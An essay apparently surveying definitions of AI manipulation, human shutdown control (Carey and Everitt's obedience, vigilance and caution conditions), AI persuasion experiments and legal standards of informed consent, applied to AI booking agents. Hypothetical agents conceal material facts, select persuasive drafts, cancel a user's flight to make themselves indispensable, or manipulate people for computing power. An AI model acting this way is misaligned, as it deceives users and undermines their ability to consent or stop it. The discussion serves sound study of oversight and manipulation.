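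Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He thought an AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

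Harms's distinction is useful, but the test misses manipulation that leaves a person's values unchanged. An agent that hides the building site passes, because the woman still values quiet as much as before. The test also penalises some changes in values that people welcome. Someone who learns how farmers keep pigs and starts to care about the pigs may think she had been ignoring something important.

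Another proposal compares a person with an idealised version of herself who has had unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. The AI counsels her if it moves her towards that self's conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. The proposal resembles full-information theories of what is good for a person and has similar problems. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result and wonders whether a person given infinite time would go mad. He also has no idea how to train an AI to aim at something so abstract.

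Tarsney asks for much less. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* with respect to a question or choice if she meets two requirements:

1. She has been presented with all the available information relevant to it.
2. She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person absorbs all of this information, reasons well about it or has unlimited time. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly reproduce with real people, so that nobody has to decide for her what is rational to think. A system that aimed at rational beliefs instead might conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects to preserve people's justified confidence in vaccines.

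On his account, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a hotel is quiet, but would put it at 60 percent in semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95 percent, because she is then 35 points away instead of 30. A message is manipulative if it leads her to pick an option that she would rank, in semi-ideal conditions, below the one she would otherwise have picked.

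The three tests disagree about some simple cases:

| What the agent does | Her values if the AI had done nothing | Her idealised self | Semi-ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully says that a museum closes on Mondays, so she changes her dates | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hides the building site, so she books a hotel she would have rejected | Allowed | Manipulation | Manipulation |
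| Tells her true stories about floods, so she cares much more about her emissions | Penalised | Depends where reflection would lead her | Depends what she would endorse |
| Falsely says that one seat is left, hurrying her onto a flight she would have endorsed anyway | Allowed | Allowed | Deceptive about the seat, not manipulative about the flight |

Tarsney's test gives the most sensible answers, but the last row shows a weakness in using it as a standard for consent. The agent took away her chance to think, and that still matters even though she would have chosen the same flight. Tarsney focuses on the choice a person ends up making, and consent also depends on how she made it.

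His conditions also raise the problem of selection again. Someone has to present "all the available information" in some order, and a person might endorse one hotel after reading the complaints first and another after reading the praise first. Researchers could test for this by varying the order. If people's choices kept changing with it, there would be no single semi-ideal choice to use as a benchmark.

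### Can another system detect it?

Measuring manipulation directly would mean recording what people choose without the AI, what they choose after hearing from it, and what they endorse after proper research. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. He therefore proposes two safeguards. The first is *defensive systems*, which are AIs trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. Such a system might attach a note about the building site to the agent's message.

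The second safeguard is *extreme transparency*. "Which bot?" rules would require AI-generated content to identify the exact version of the model that wrote it. "What prompt?" rules would require a record of the model's instructions, which could reveal that the company told the agent to promote the hotel with the bar. "Original output" rules would require the full, unedited text, so that nobody could quote it selectively.

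Tarsney thinks defenders have a natural advantage, partly because a liar has to keep each lie consistent with the last. This is a good reason to be optimistic about defending against lies, but it doesn't apply to an agent that misleads by selecting true statements, because true statements are always consistent with one another.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example, argued with a critic about whether a defending AI could do better. The critic imagined an attacker who tells his AI assistant to talk to Christiano, for months if necessary, until Christiano adopts an ideology and starts spreading it. The messages would look like normal conversation about philosophy, which raises the question of how Christiano's own AI would know that they weren't.

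Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as finding one. If the attacker's AI generates many messages and selects the one predicted to work best, an equally capable defending AI can make the same prediction and warn the person targeted. In his simple model, X is the judgement the person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ is the judgement they actually reach, and X″ is their AI's estimate of X. If their AI has all the information the attacker has, it can allow for the message's effect on X′, so the attacker cannot predictably push X″ in any direction.

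Christiano conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. The critic mainly worried that a message might contain a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect. The critic also considered a filter that flags anything a person wouldn't naturally say, but this would make it hard for people to persuade each other of anything the filter hadn't predicted.

A subtler attacker could generate a few natural remarks and always send the one that most favours his cause. Christiano thought a defender would eventually notice that the errors were all in the same direction, although it would never see the remarks the attacker had discarded. The agent with ten drafts works the same way, but if the company kept the rejected drafts and their predicted approval rates, an auditor could compare them with the messages sent. Tarsney's transparency rules would be more useful if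 they covered discarded drafts too.

### Human control in symbols

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, approach the problem through the user's ability to stop a system. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might influence whether she asks it to stop, and might ignore her if she does.

In their notation, *H* = 0 means that she asks the system to shut down, *S* = 0 means that it does shut down, and *U* is how good the outcome is for her, with zero as a neutral level. The system follows a policy π, and *pa* stands for the information she has when she decides. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

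- **Obedience:** P^π(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If she asks it to stop, it certainly stops. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone simply sets her request to "stop", whatever she would otherwise have said.
- **Ensured vigilance:** with probability 1, if E^π[*U* | *pa*] < E^π[*U*(*S*=0) | *pa*], then *H* = 0. Whenever her information implies that letting it continue would be worse for her on average than stopping it, she asks it to stop.
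- **Caution:** E^π[*U*(*S*=0)] ≥ 0. Stopping it doesn't leave her below the neutral level on average.

*U*(*S*=0) is how well she would do if the system were shut down. Without the caution condition, a system could make itself indispensable. For example, an agent that cancels her old flight before asking her to approve the new one leaves her with no flight if she says no.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy meeting all three conditions gives the person an expected outcome of at least zero, where zero is neutral. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as if the system always stopped, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

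Vigilance is very demanding because the expected outcomes depend on the system's actual policy, including how it decides what to tell a person. If the system passes on only good news, she has to discount that news by the right amount, which few people could do without knowing the policy.

The conditions also permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt say a system could still influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about other things, as long as it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate a person into being vigilant.

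They define a second property, *shutdown alignment*, which requires a system to stop whenever continuing would be worse for the user, given the information she has, whether or not she asks. In one of their examples, the system manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she says. It still counts as aligned because it has worked out what she really values, even though she never authorised the good result she gets.

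### Whether there is a line to find

Byrnes suspects that these attempts fail because manipulation has no precise definition. He notes that someone watching a man reach for his coffee can't predict each hand movement but can predict that he will drink it. In his account, many such experiences lead people to picture a self that acts on its wants, and whose wants have no earlier cause. On this picture, an act is manipulated if its causes lead back to someone else's will. When Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that the press was really Bob's doing.

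But wants have causes, such as hunger hormones, upbringing and what someone read last week. Byrnes concludes that the everyday distinction rests on a confused idea of free will, and that it makes less sense the better one can predict a person. A very capable AI could predict people well, so he doubts that a desire not to manipulate them would restrain it. It could describe what it was doing as counsel, as people do. His example is the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which avoids the word "manipulate".

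Byrnes's argument seems strongest for changes in what people want, and weaker for deception. One commenter on the post described deception without mentioning free will. One party makes false or partial statements that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. That description covers the building site but not the lonely woman and the bar, where the agent changed what she wanted without making her beliefs less accurate.

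He also considers an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting. He thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well, and it would rule out the agent with a commission. But he objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments without aiming at any particular conclusion. Someone still has to choose which arguments to explain, but this is close to what we would hope for from a doctor or an honest travel agent.

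Other proposals work less well. Having an AI avoid large effects on people doesn't separate advice from brainwashing, because both can change a person's life. Another proposal treats someone as an agent if an observer can predict her goals more easily than the actions she will take to reach them. But a person who was brainwashed into wanting paperclips and then made a clever plan to get them would still count as an agent.

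Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, hopes that AI can avoid the question of what people value by giving them more power to get whatever they want. He measures a person's *empowerment* as the most information her actions *A* could carry about what she later observes, *X*. This is the maximum of I(*A*; *X*) over the ways she might choose her actions.

Cannell's section on "Cartesian objections" addresses the problem that this mathematics treats a mind as if it stood outside the physical world. Someone who types into a program that echoes every word scores very highly, and so does someone in front of a mirror, though neither has much power. Measuring effects on the state of the world instead of on observations helps. Other problems remain, since a real mind can be unplugged. Some string of characters would also give the person who typed it billions of dollars in cryptocurrency,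 and a naive measure would count her as already rich even though she has no way to find the string. Cannell sets these problems aside because any powerful AI would need to solve them for its own purposes.

Byrnes read the section as a reply to the worry that human desires can be manipulated, and objected that an AI that simply wants paperclips has nothing like a person's uncertainty about what to want. Cannell answered in the comments that the section concerned only how to define empowerment precisely. He granted that an empowered person may still be manipulated, since manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. Parents face the same trade-off with their children, and he thinks any approach to AI alignment will involve it too. His proposal therefore doesn't establish when influence undermines consent.

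Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI which does what people intend is not safe enough, because it can also change what they intend. In their simulations, truthful and non-coercive systems could change people's values drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than that of other sources. Simulations are weak evidence about real people, but the fixed limit the paper suggests on an AI's influence over values has an advantage over Harms's test, because it allows some change.

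Byrnes is looking for a definition that would withstand a superintelligent AI's search for loopholes, but a regulator doesn't need one that strong. Another commenter on his post proposed the more modest test of whether the result depends on whom the AI is talking to. Suppose 500 users ask an agent for a quiet hotel and 500 ask for nightlife. If 80 percent of both groups book the same hotel, and that hotel pays the agent's company a commission, the users' wishes probably didn't decide the booking. The company could have an innocent explanation, such as a hotel with a noisy bar and a silent annexe, and the test would miss an agent that gets each user to overspend in a different way. A regulator could still use it to find some manipulation without settling anything about free will.

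Consent also affects whether influence counts as manipulation. A commenter pointed out that people sometimes agree to let someone change what they want, as in therapy or coaching. Someone else replied that clients sometimes feel afterwards that a coach manipulated them, because they had only predicted that the changes would be good and had not approved whatever the coach might do. If the woman asks her agent to talk her out of expensive hotels, it is helping her when it reminds her of her debts, but she hasn't agreed to let it use those debts to sell her insurance.

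### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

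Compared with the neutral conversation, randomly chosen crowd workers moved people 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, elite debaters (including four world champions) 8.3, and AI about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each, and they could earn bonuses for doing well. When 43 of them returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, they improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

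The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. This is a correlation across 13 groups of conversations, so it doesn't prove that extra claims caused the difference.

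The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

These results don't show that the AI manipulated anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's views moved, but Tarsney's test would also require knowing what those people would have thought after seeing all the evidence. Some may have moved closer to that view. Earlier studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that chatbots could lead people both into conspiracy beliefs and out of them, so the same skill can be used to mislead or to inform.

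But the participants were poor judges of whether they were being informed. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. A hospital or company should therefore put little weight on a person's statement that she feels well informed after talking to a chatbot. Labelling the chatbot's messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

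An approval screen is much less dangerous than a long conversation if length is what gives AI its advantage. It still carries some risk, because the AI that wrote short messages moved people nearly ten points. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a system that researchers had instructed to persuade them. A user's agent has no such instruction unless the company gives it one or trains it to get approvals, so these results are evidence of what such an agent could do, not of how often agents do it.

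Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring for politics than for consent, because people can change their minds before the next vote, while a patient who agrees to an operation under the influence of a persuasive chatbot may have had it long before the influence fades.

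## How much understanding is enough

Feeling well informed is poor evidence of understanding enough to consent, and tests of what people know often give discouraging results. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. Of these patients, 29 percent thought researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent weren't sure. Sixty-four percent didn't recognise that joining the trial carried risks beyond those of ordinary cancer care.

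If valid consent requires understanding such facts, most of these patients never gave it, and the researchers wronged them. Yet this kind of research continued, and few ethicists objected. The ethicists may have been too complacent, or patients may be able to get some important facts wrong and still validly consent, in which case the usual view of informed consent requires too much understanding.

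### Substantial understanding

Faden and Beauchamp's standard is the most demanding in common use. It requires a person to substantially understand the facts about an act that she would consider relevant to her decision. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty says such a standard normally covers what the act is, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. He attributes the same view to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

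The word "substantially" allows for gaps in understanding. A patient doesn't need to know the exact probability of every side effect, and she needs far less than all the available information, which she would have under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. For risks, Millum and Bromwich suggest that a rough idea of the most common and most serious harms would be adequate.

The argument for this standard comes from Faden and Beauchamp's idea of authorisation. Suppose a woman agrees to an operation without realising that it will leave her infertile. She signed the form, but she never decided to accept that result, so she can hardly share responsibility for it.

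Millum and Bromwich object by comparing two versions of a drug trial. In the first, a researcher tells a volunteer about risks A and B and warns him that there may be others. The drug also has risk C, but nobody knows that yet. He understands everything she tells him and agrees, and his consent seems valid. In the second version, she knows about risk C and doesn't tell him, and his consent seems invalid. But he understands the same things in both versions, so his understanding can't explain the difference in validity.

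One reply is that the volunteer must understand everything relevant that he *could* have learned. Millum and Bromwich answer by adding an acquaintance to the first version of the case. She has just read an unpublished study and knows about risk C. The volunteer could have learned about the risk from her, but it would be strange if her having read the study made his consent to the researcher invalid.

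Faden and Beauchamp have a better reply. They also require that nobody else substantially control the decision, and a researcher who hides a risk is controlling it. They can therefore accept what the two versions show, that understanding isn't the only thing that matters. The cancer survey is a harder problem for them, because many of those patients surely lacked substantial understanding of their trials. Faden and Beauchamp would have to say that many of the patients didn't autonomously authorise what happened.

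### What the doctor has to say

Courts can't directly observe what a patient understands, so they have concentrated on what the doctor disclosed. In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor warned him of the danger. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Applied to consent, this rule requires a doctor to disclose what competent doctors customarily disclose. *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, a systematic review, describes this as "all information that a reasonable practitioner would provide".

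This rule has practical advantages. Doctors know which risks are serious, they can find out in advance what the law requires of them, and a court can ask expert witnesses what the custom is. But if every doctor keeps quiet about a risk, the rule implies that none of them does wrong. Doctors also don't learn in medical training how much risk of paralysis a patient should accept to get rid of back pain. A defender of the rule could allow courts to overrule a bad custom, but would then need another standard for deciding which customs are bad.

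An American appeals court set a standard for what doctors must tell patients in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon had operated on a nineteen-year-old's back without mentioning an approximately 1 percent risk of paralysis, and the patient ended up partly paralysed after falling from his hospital bed. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) describes this ruling and a similar Californian one, *Cobbs v. Grant*, as attempts to put the patient at the centre.

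The reasonable-person standard recognizes that the decision belongs to the patient, and it gives doctors a test they can apply without knowing what each patient privately cares about. It also answers the complaint that there are too many risks to explain, since, as Beauchamp and Faden point out, doctors need to explain only the material ones. Its weakness is that actual patients differ from the hypothetical reasonable patient. A surgeon who told a violinist only what most people want to know might not mention the risk of numbness in a fingertip.

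In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled on which risks a doctor must disclose. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby, and the baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10 percent risk of getting stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her, partly because the doctor thought that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would. A surgeon who knows, or should know, that a patient is a violinist must therefore mention a risk to her fingertip.

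A purely personal standard would go further, requiring the doctor to disclose whatever this patient would find material, even if he had no way of knowing it. This respects her authority over her own body, including her right to decide for odd reasons. But a patient who has suffered a complication may sincerely believe that she would have wanted to know about it, and the doctor can't go back and tell her. Millum and Bromwich's practical answer is that the person seeking consent should start with the facts that would reasonably be expected to matter, then ask what else the patient would like to know. Chwang, in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, also ties disclosure to what the patient needs to know to make her decision.

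These rules mostly determine when a patient can sue for negligence. Under English law and most American law, a patient who understands in broad terms what an operation is has consented to it, even if the doctor wrongly left out a risk. The doctor may owe her compensation but hasn't committed battery. The law already uses a low standard for deciding whether she consented and a higher one for deciding whether her doctor told her enough.

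### Why disclosure and understanding come apart

Codes of research ethics usually treat what researchers must disclose and what volunteers must understand as the same list. Millum and Bromwich think each list can include things the other doesn't. A volunteer must understand that signing the form gives consent, but the researcher needn't say so, because the volunteer almost certainly knows. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to disclose who is funding the study, but a volunteer's consent can still be valid if he forgets this a minute later.

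They think the requirements differ because they prevent different failures. Understanding is necessary for the person to be consenting at all. Disclosure keeps the other party from controlling her decision by controlling what she knows. A researcher must therefore disclose a fact if and only if:

1. she knows it;
2. she has reason to think that it is relevant to the person's decision; and
3. she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

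If up to a third of patients get a bad headache after a lumbar puncture, a consent form that says headaches happen "in rare cases" is deceptive. Leaving the headache out to spare patients worry would be equally deceptive. A researcher also hasn't properly disclosed the risks if she explains them in English to a volunteer who she knows speaks only Spanish.

The requirement that the researcher know the fact is hard to apply to AI agents. If an agent's software retrieves the conditions of a fare, including that it is non-refundable, but no employee ever sees them, it is unclear whether the company knew them. Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who is negligently ignorant of a risk fails in her professional duty but doesn't control the volunteer's decision, because she knows no more than he does. A company could exploit that distinction by keeping its staff ignorant. It seems more sensible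 to count whatever the agent has retrieved as known to the company, because the company built the system that determines what the user sees.

### The least a person must understand

If disclosure protects people from hidden risks, they may need to understand less to give consent. Millum and Bromwich require a person to understand only three things: that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They argue that nothing less would count as consent to the act. If a patient mishears a doctor's request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic, his "yes" doesn't permit the blood draw. But people can permit an act without knowing its risks or purpose, as when someone lends a friend her car for an hour without asking why he needs it.

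This standard requires a little more than it seems to, because knowing what an act is includes knowing what people normally mean by it. "Drawing blood" means taking a small amount of blood from the arm with a thin needle. A nurse who took two pints couldn't defend herself by saying that the patient had agreed to have blood drawn. Similarly, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Vincent's mistake about the width of the biopsy needle matters because it concerns what the doctor will do to him.

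Dougherty asks whether consent requires even this much understanding. In one example, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something surprising to him, and Cameron agrees without knowing what it will be. Dougherty is inclined to answer that Cameron has a rough idea of what people mean by a surprise, which is why he could object if Taylor punched him. A user who tells her agent to "book me a surprise weekend" has likewise agreed to a range of hotels and flights, but not to the agent selling her car.

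A more plausible objection is that the minimal standard is too low. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has epilepsy and is volunteering for an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window and skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, so he seems to meet the standard, yet enrolling him seems wrong. Millum and Bromwich agree that it would be wrong, but they say this is because the doctor would be failing in a separate duty to help him decide well, which grows stronger the more he has to lose. On their view, his consent may still be valid.

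This reply works less well for one of Dougherty's cases. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a collapsed shelter. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers to free him safely, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter will collapse further and kill him first. Or she can prop up the structure with a beam, which will crush his foot. They share no language, but she conveys by gesture that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

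The medic has told the patient everything she can, and he knows roughly what she will do. But he doesn't know how great the danger of paralysis is or that he could wait. Dougherty concludes that his thumbs-up can't justify moving him, so the medic must act in his best interests, as she would if he were unconscious. Millum and Bromwich could answer that his consent was valid and that the medic also has a duty to look after him. She might do the same thing on either view. But Dougherty's view explains why, if he ended up paralysed, it would be hollow for her to say that he had agreed to it.

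### When someone else has checked the risks

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan defends ignorant consent in a narrower set of cases. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, he argues that the usual view wrongly treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for what volunteers understand, and would shut down many ethical studies. His argument covers trials that have ethics committee approval, comply with the regulations, are past the first phase of testing, and offer participants benefits that outweigh the risks to them. In these trials, he argues, a competent adult who hears the relevant information and freely agrees to join gives valid consent even if she misunderstands the balance of risk and benefit.

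Sreenivasan reasons that people need to understand risks to protect their interests, which an independent committee has already done here. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trial meets his conditions. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies to collect data. These carry some risk and don't benefit the patient, so joining is slightly worse for her than ordinary care. In the few studies that add no procedures, a participant who thinks her treatment is meant to benefit her is right, so she has no misconception to excuse.

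Bromwich's objection is strong when the patient can get the same treatment outside the trial. If the patient can get it only by joining, a blood draw hardly changes the balance of risks and benefits, and Sreenivasan's argument may still apply. Bromwich points out that extending his argument to all low-risk research would remove its justification, because participants' interests would no longer be fully protected.

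The idea that consent exists only to protect interests has another problem. Sreenivasan suggests treating an ignorant decision to join a trial like an ignorant decision to stay out, which everyone accepts as valid. Bromwich answers that the two differ because someone who ignorantly refuses may miss out on a benefit, but nobody touches her body without permission. A patient may also refuse an operation that would be good for her, so its benefit alone can't show that she permitted it.

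### Facts that would have changed her mind

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) argues that a missing fact can make consent invalid, however trivial it seems to others. He calls a fact a *deal breaker* if, all things considered, the person is unwilling to go ahead given that fact. He thinks that lying about one's job or romantic intentions to get someone into bed is a serious wrong if the truth would have been a deal breaker, because the other person hasn't validly consented to the sex. His main target is the belief that such lies are only a minor wrong.

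Dougherty supports this with a more ordinary example. Aisha asks to leave her dog in a friend's flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that it is a Great Dane, and he gives her his key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, she can't say that he agreed to let in "her dog". Dougherty explains this with what he calls the Intentions Thesis: "The rights that we waive are the rights that we intend to waive." People's intentions have unspoken limits, so the friend hadn't agreed to a rabid Great Dane either, even though he never thought about rabies.

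A problem with the Intentions Thesis is that consent can be invalid under it even when nobody deceives anyone. In one example, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid but says that Candace is blameless, since she couldn't reasonably have known.

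Bromwich and Millum (2018) argue in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that this makes invalid consent far too common. They describe two people at the end of a successful first date. No single fact about either person is likely to put the other off, but there are many such facts. If 200 of them each had an independent 1 percent chance of being a deal breaker, the chance of at least one would be about 87 percent. The couple would then have a duty to spend an hour or more going through possible objections before going any further.

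Regret raises a similar problem for Dougherty's view. Suppose a married man tells a woman the truth about his marriage, she sleeps with him anyway, and she then feels so guilty that she would have refused if she had known how it would feel. Bromwich and Millum say that Dougherty's view wrongly implies her consent was invalid. They also ask which missing facts should count. Someone might refuse if she learned one unwelcome fact about a person, but agree again if she also learned several good ones.

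Dougherty replies that honest ignorance is a full excuse and that people can reduce the risk of mistakes by talking to each other. He adds that property law can protect people who relied on an agreement in good faith. This answers the worry about blame but still leaves many people acting without valid consent. Bromwich and Millum avoid that result by arguing that a lie or an omission invalidates consent when one party uses it to control the other's decision, so Aisha lacks permission and Candace has it.

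Other critics deny that every decisive lie is serious. *Consent and Deception*, a reply to Dougherty, defends the ordinary distinction between serious and less serious deceptions. Sommers, a legal scholar, found that people often think someone has consented even when that person was lied to. Popular opinion doesn't settle the question, and Dougherty expects his view to conflict with common intuitions, but a company takes a risk if it assumes that its users share a philosopher's idea of consent.

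### Higher stakes and choices that can't be undone

The standards discussed so far set the same threshold for every choice. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock raise the threshold for competence as the choice becomes more dangerous. A confused patient might be competent to accept an antibiotic for a life-threatening infection but not to refuse it. They argue that the threshold has to balance respect for people's choices against protection from harm, and that protection matters more when a mistake would be worse.

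Critics find it odd that a patient could be competent to say yes but not no to the same question, since both answers require her to understand the same facts. Defenders reply that the threshold reflects how confident others should be in her decision before they let her bear the consequences, not how difficult the question is. This is reasonable, but it lets doctors call a patient incompetent because they dislike her answer.

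Dougherty extends a similar idea to understanding. He holds that nobody can rely on a person's choice if they know she wasn't in a good enough position to make it, and that what counts as good enough depends on the choice. People should be more sober to get a tattoo than to ride a roller coaster. If the standard is too low, consent doesn't protect people, and if it is too high, they miss out on things they value. Millum and Bromwich instead make the extra demand part of the doctor's duty to help people decide well. On both views, a doctor shouldn't enroll Billy without first making sure he understands.

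The extension treats refusals differently from Buchanan and Brock's view, which may require more of a patient who refuses when refusing is the more dangerous option. Dougherty thinks a refusal can count even when the person understands too little to consent, so a thumbs-down from the refugee would have made it harder to justify moving him. His approach is better for AI agents because a user should be able to stop a payment without first proving that she understands it.

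The same reasoning supports requiring more understanding for choices that people can't undo. Suppose a user misunderstands one approval in twenty. If she can cancel a mistaken booking when she notices it, she loses a few minutes. If each mistake costs her £300 that she can't recover, she loses an average of £15 per approval, so it's worth spending some time to check that she has understood. The size of the payment alone is a bad guide to how much she needs to understand, because deleting her only copy of a photograph is free but can't be undone.

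### Asking her to explain it back

Asking someone to explain the choice in her own words is one way to find out whether she understands it. This would probably have revealed Vincent's mistake. Koch wants the law to require something similar. In addition to their existing duties, doctors would have to make sure that the patient understands the risks, benefits and alternatives. Some judges have already said that comprehension matters. *Improving Consent Documentation in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* quotes a 1994 ruling in *Butler v. South Fulton Medical Center* that even a patient who receives proper disclosure "must comprehend what the physician is saying".

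Better explanations can help people pass comprehension tests. Mantell, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, reports a study in Haiti in which a social worker explained a research consent form in depth, using visual props. Eighty percent of those who received this explanation passed a comprehension test, a better result than with the standard single meeting. The intensive care paper also cites a review of 65 randomised trials that found several effective ways to improve patients' understanding. Poor understanding is therefore partly due to poor explanations, although the Haitian study shows that some people will fail even after a good one.

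It is harder to decide what to do with people who fail a test of understanding. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts what people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research, and listed the facts that at least 70 percent of the panel agreed on. According to Millum and Bromwich, about a third of potential participants still hadn't understood everything on the list after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30 percent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who got them wrong. *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966* quotes Beskow and Weinfurt's suggestion that understanding might be better seen as an ethical aspiration than a requirement.

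The experts may have been consistent. Giving a sample to a biobank is low-risk, so someone who misunderstands part of it is unlikely to make a terrible decision. The experts might reasonably have insisted on a pass for brain surgery. But they should then have described some facts on their list as useful to know rather than as required for valid consent.

How to test understanding also depends on what understanding is. Bair, in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (2026), observes that institutions treat it as a private mental state that patients acquire by receiving information. A patient who repeats "a 1 percent risk of paralysis" has received the information. It would be better to ask her what she would do about her job if she were paralysed, because she can't answer that just by remembering the leaflet.

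A company could test its users in the same way. Before a large payment, an agent might ask, "What happens if you cancel this flight next week?" If it asked before every action, people would soon answer as thoughtlessly as they now click through approvals, so asking makes sense only before expensive or irreversible actions. The agent also shouldn't write both the question and the answer it accepts, because if it has the fare conditions wrong, it will mark the user correct for repeating its mistake.

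### The standards applied to three cases

The standards are easier to compare if each of the three people has a different gap in her or his knowledge:

- **The patient** understands the biopsy, its main risks and the alternative of waiting for another scan. Her doctor doesn't mention that a diagnostic model marked the shadow. She would have wanted to know, but she would still have agreed.
- **The loan applicant** gets a short, clear form saying that the bank will obtain his credit report and that a score will decide his application. He skims it and learns only that the bank will look at his credit history. He would have signed anyway.
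- **The user** sees a message with the price and dates of a flight. Her agent has retrieved the fare conditions but doesn't tell her that the fare is non-refundable. She would have refused it.

The first, fifth, seventh and eighth standards in the table are tests of whether consent is valid. The customary, reasonable-person and particular-person standards are tests only of whether the other party disclosed enough. Sreenivasan wrote about research, so his row extends his reasoning beyond research.

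| Standard | Patient | Applicant | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial understanding (Faden and Beauchamp) | Probably valid, despite one gap | Doubtful, as he doesn't know what will decide his application | Invalid |
| Customary disclosure (*Bolam*) | Enough, if doctors don't usually mention the model | Enough, if other banks use similar forms | No clear verdict, as agents have no settled professional custom |
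| Reasonable person (*Canterbury*) | Depends on whether a reasonable patient would care about the model | Enough | Not enough |
| Particular person | Not enough on the purely personal version; under *Montgomery*, only if the doctor should have known she would care | Enough | Not enough |
| Minimal understanding, with Millum and Bromwich's disclosure rule | Valid | Valid | She understands enough, but the omission makes her consent invalid |
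| Independent protection (Sreenivasan) | Probably valid, if independent experts have found the biopsy to be in her interest | No verdict, as nobody has checked that the deal is good for him | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Deal breakers (Dougherty, 2013) | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
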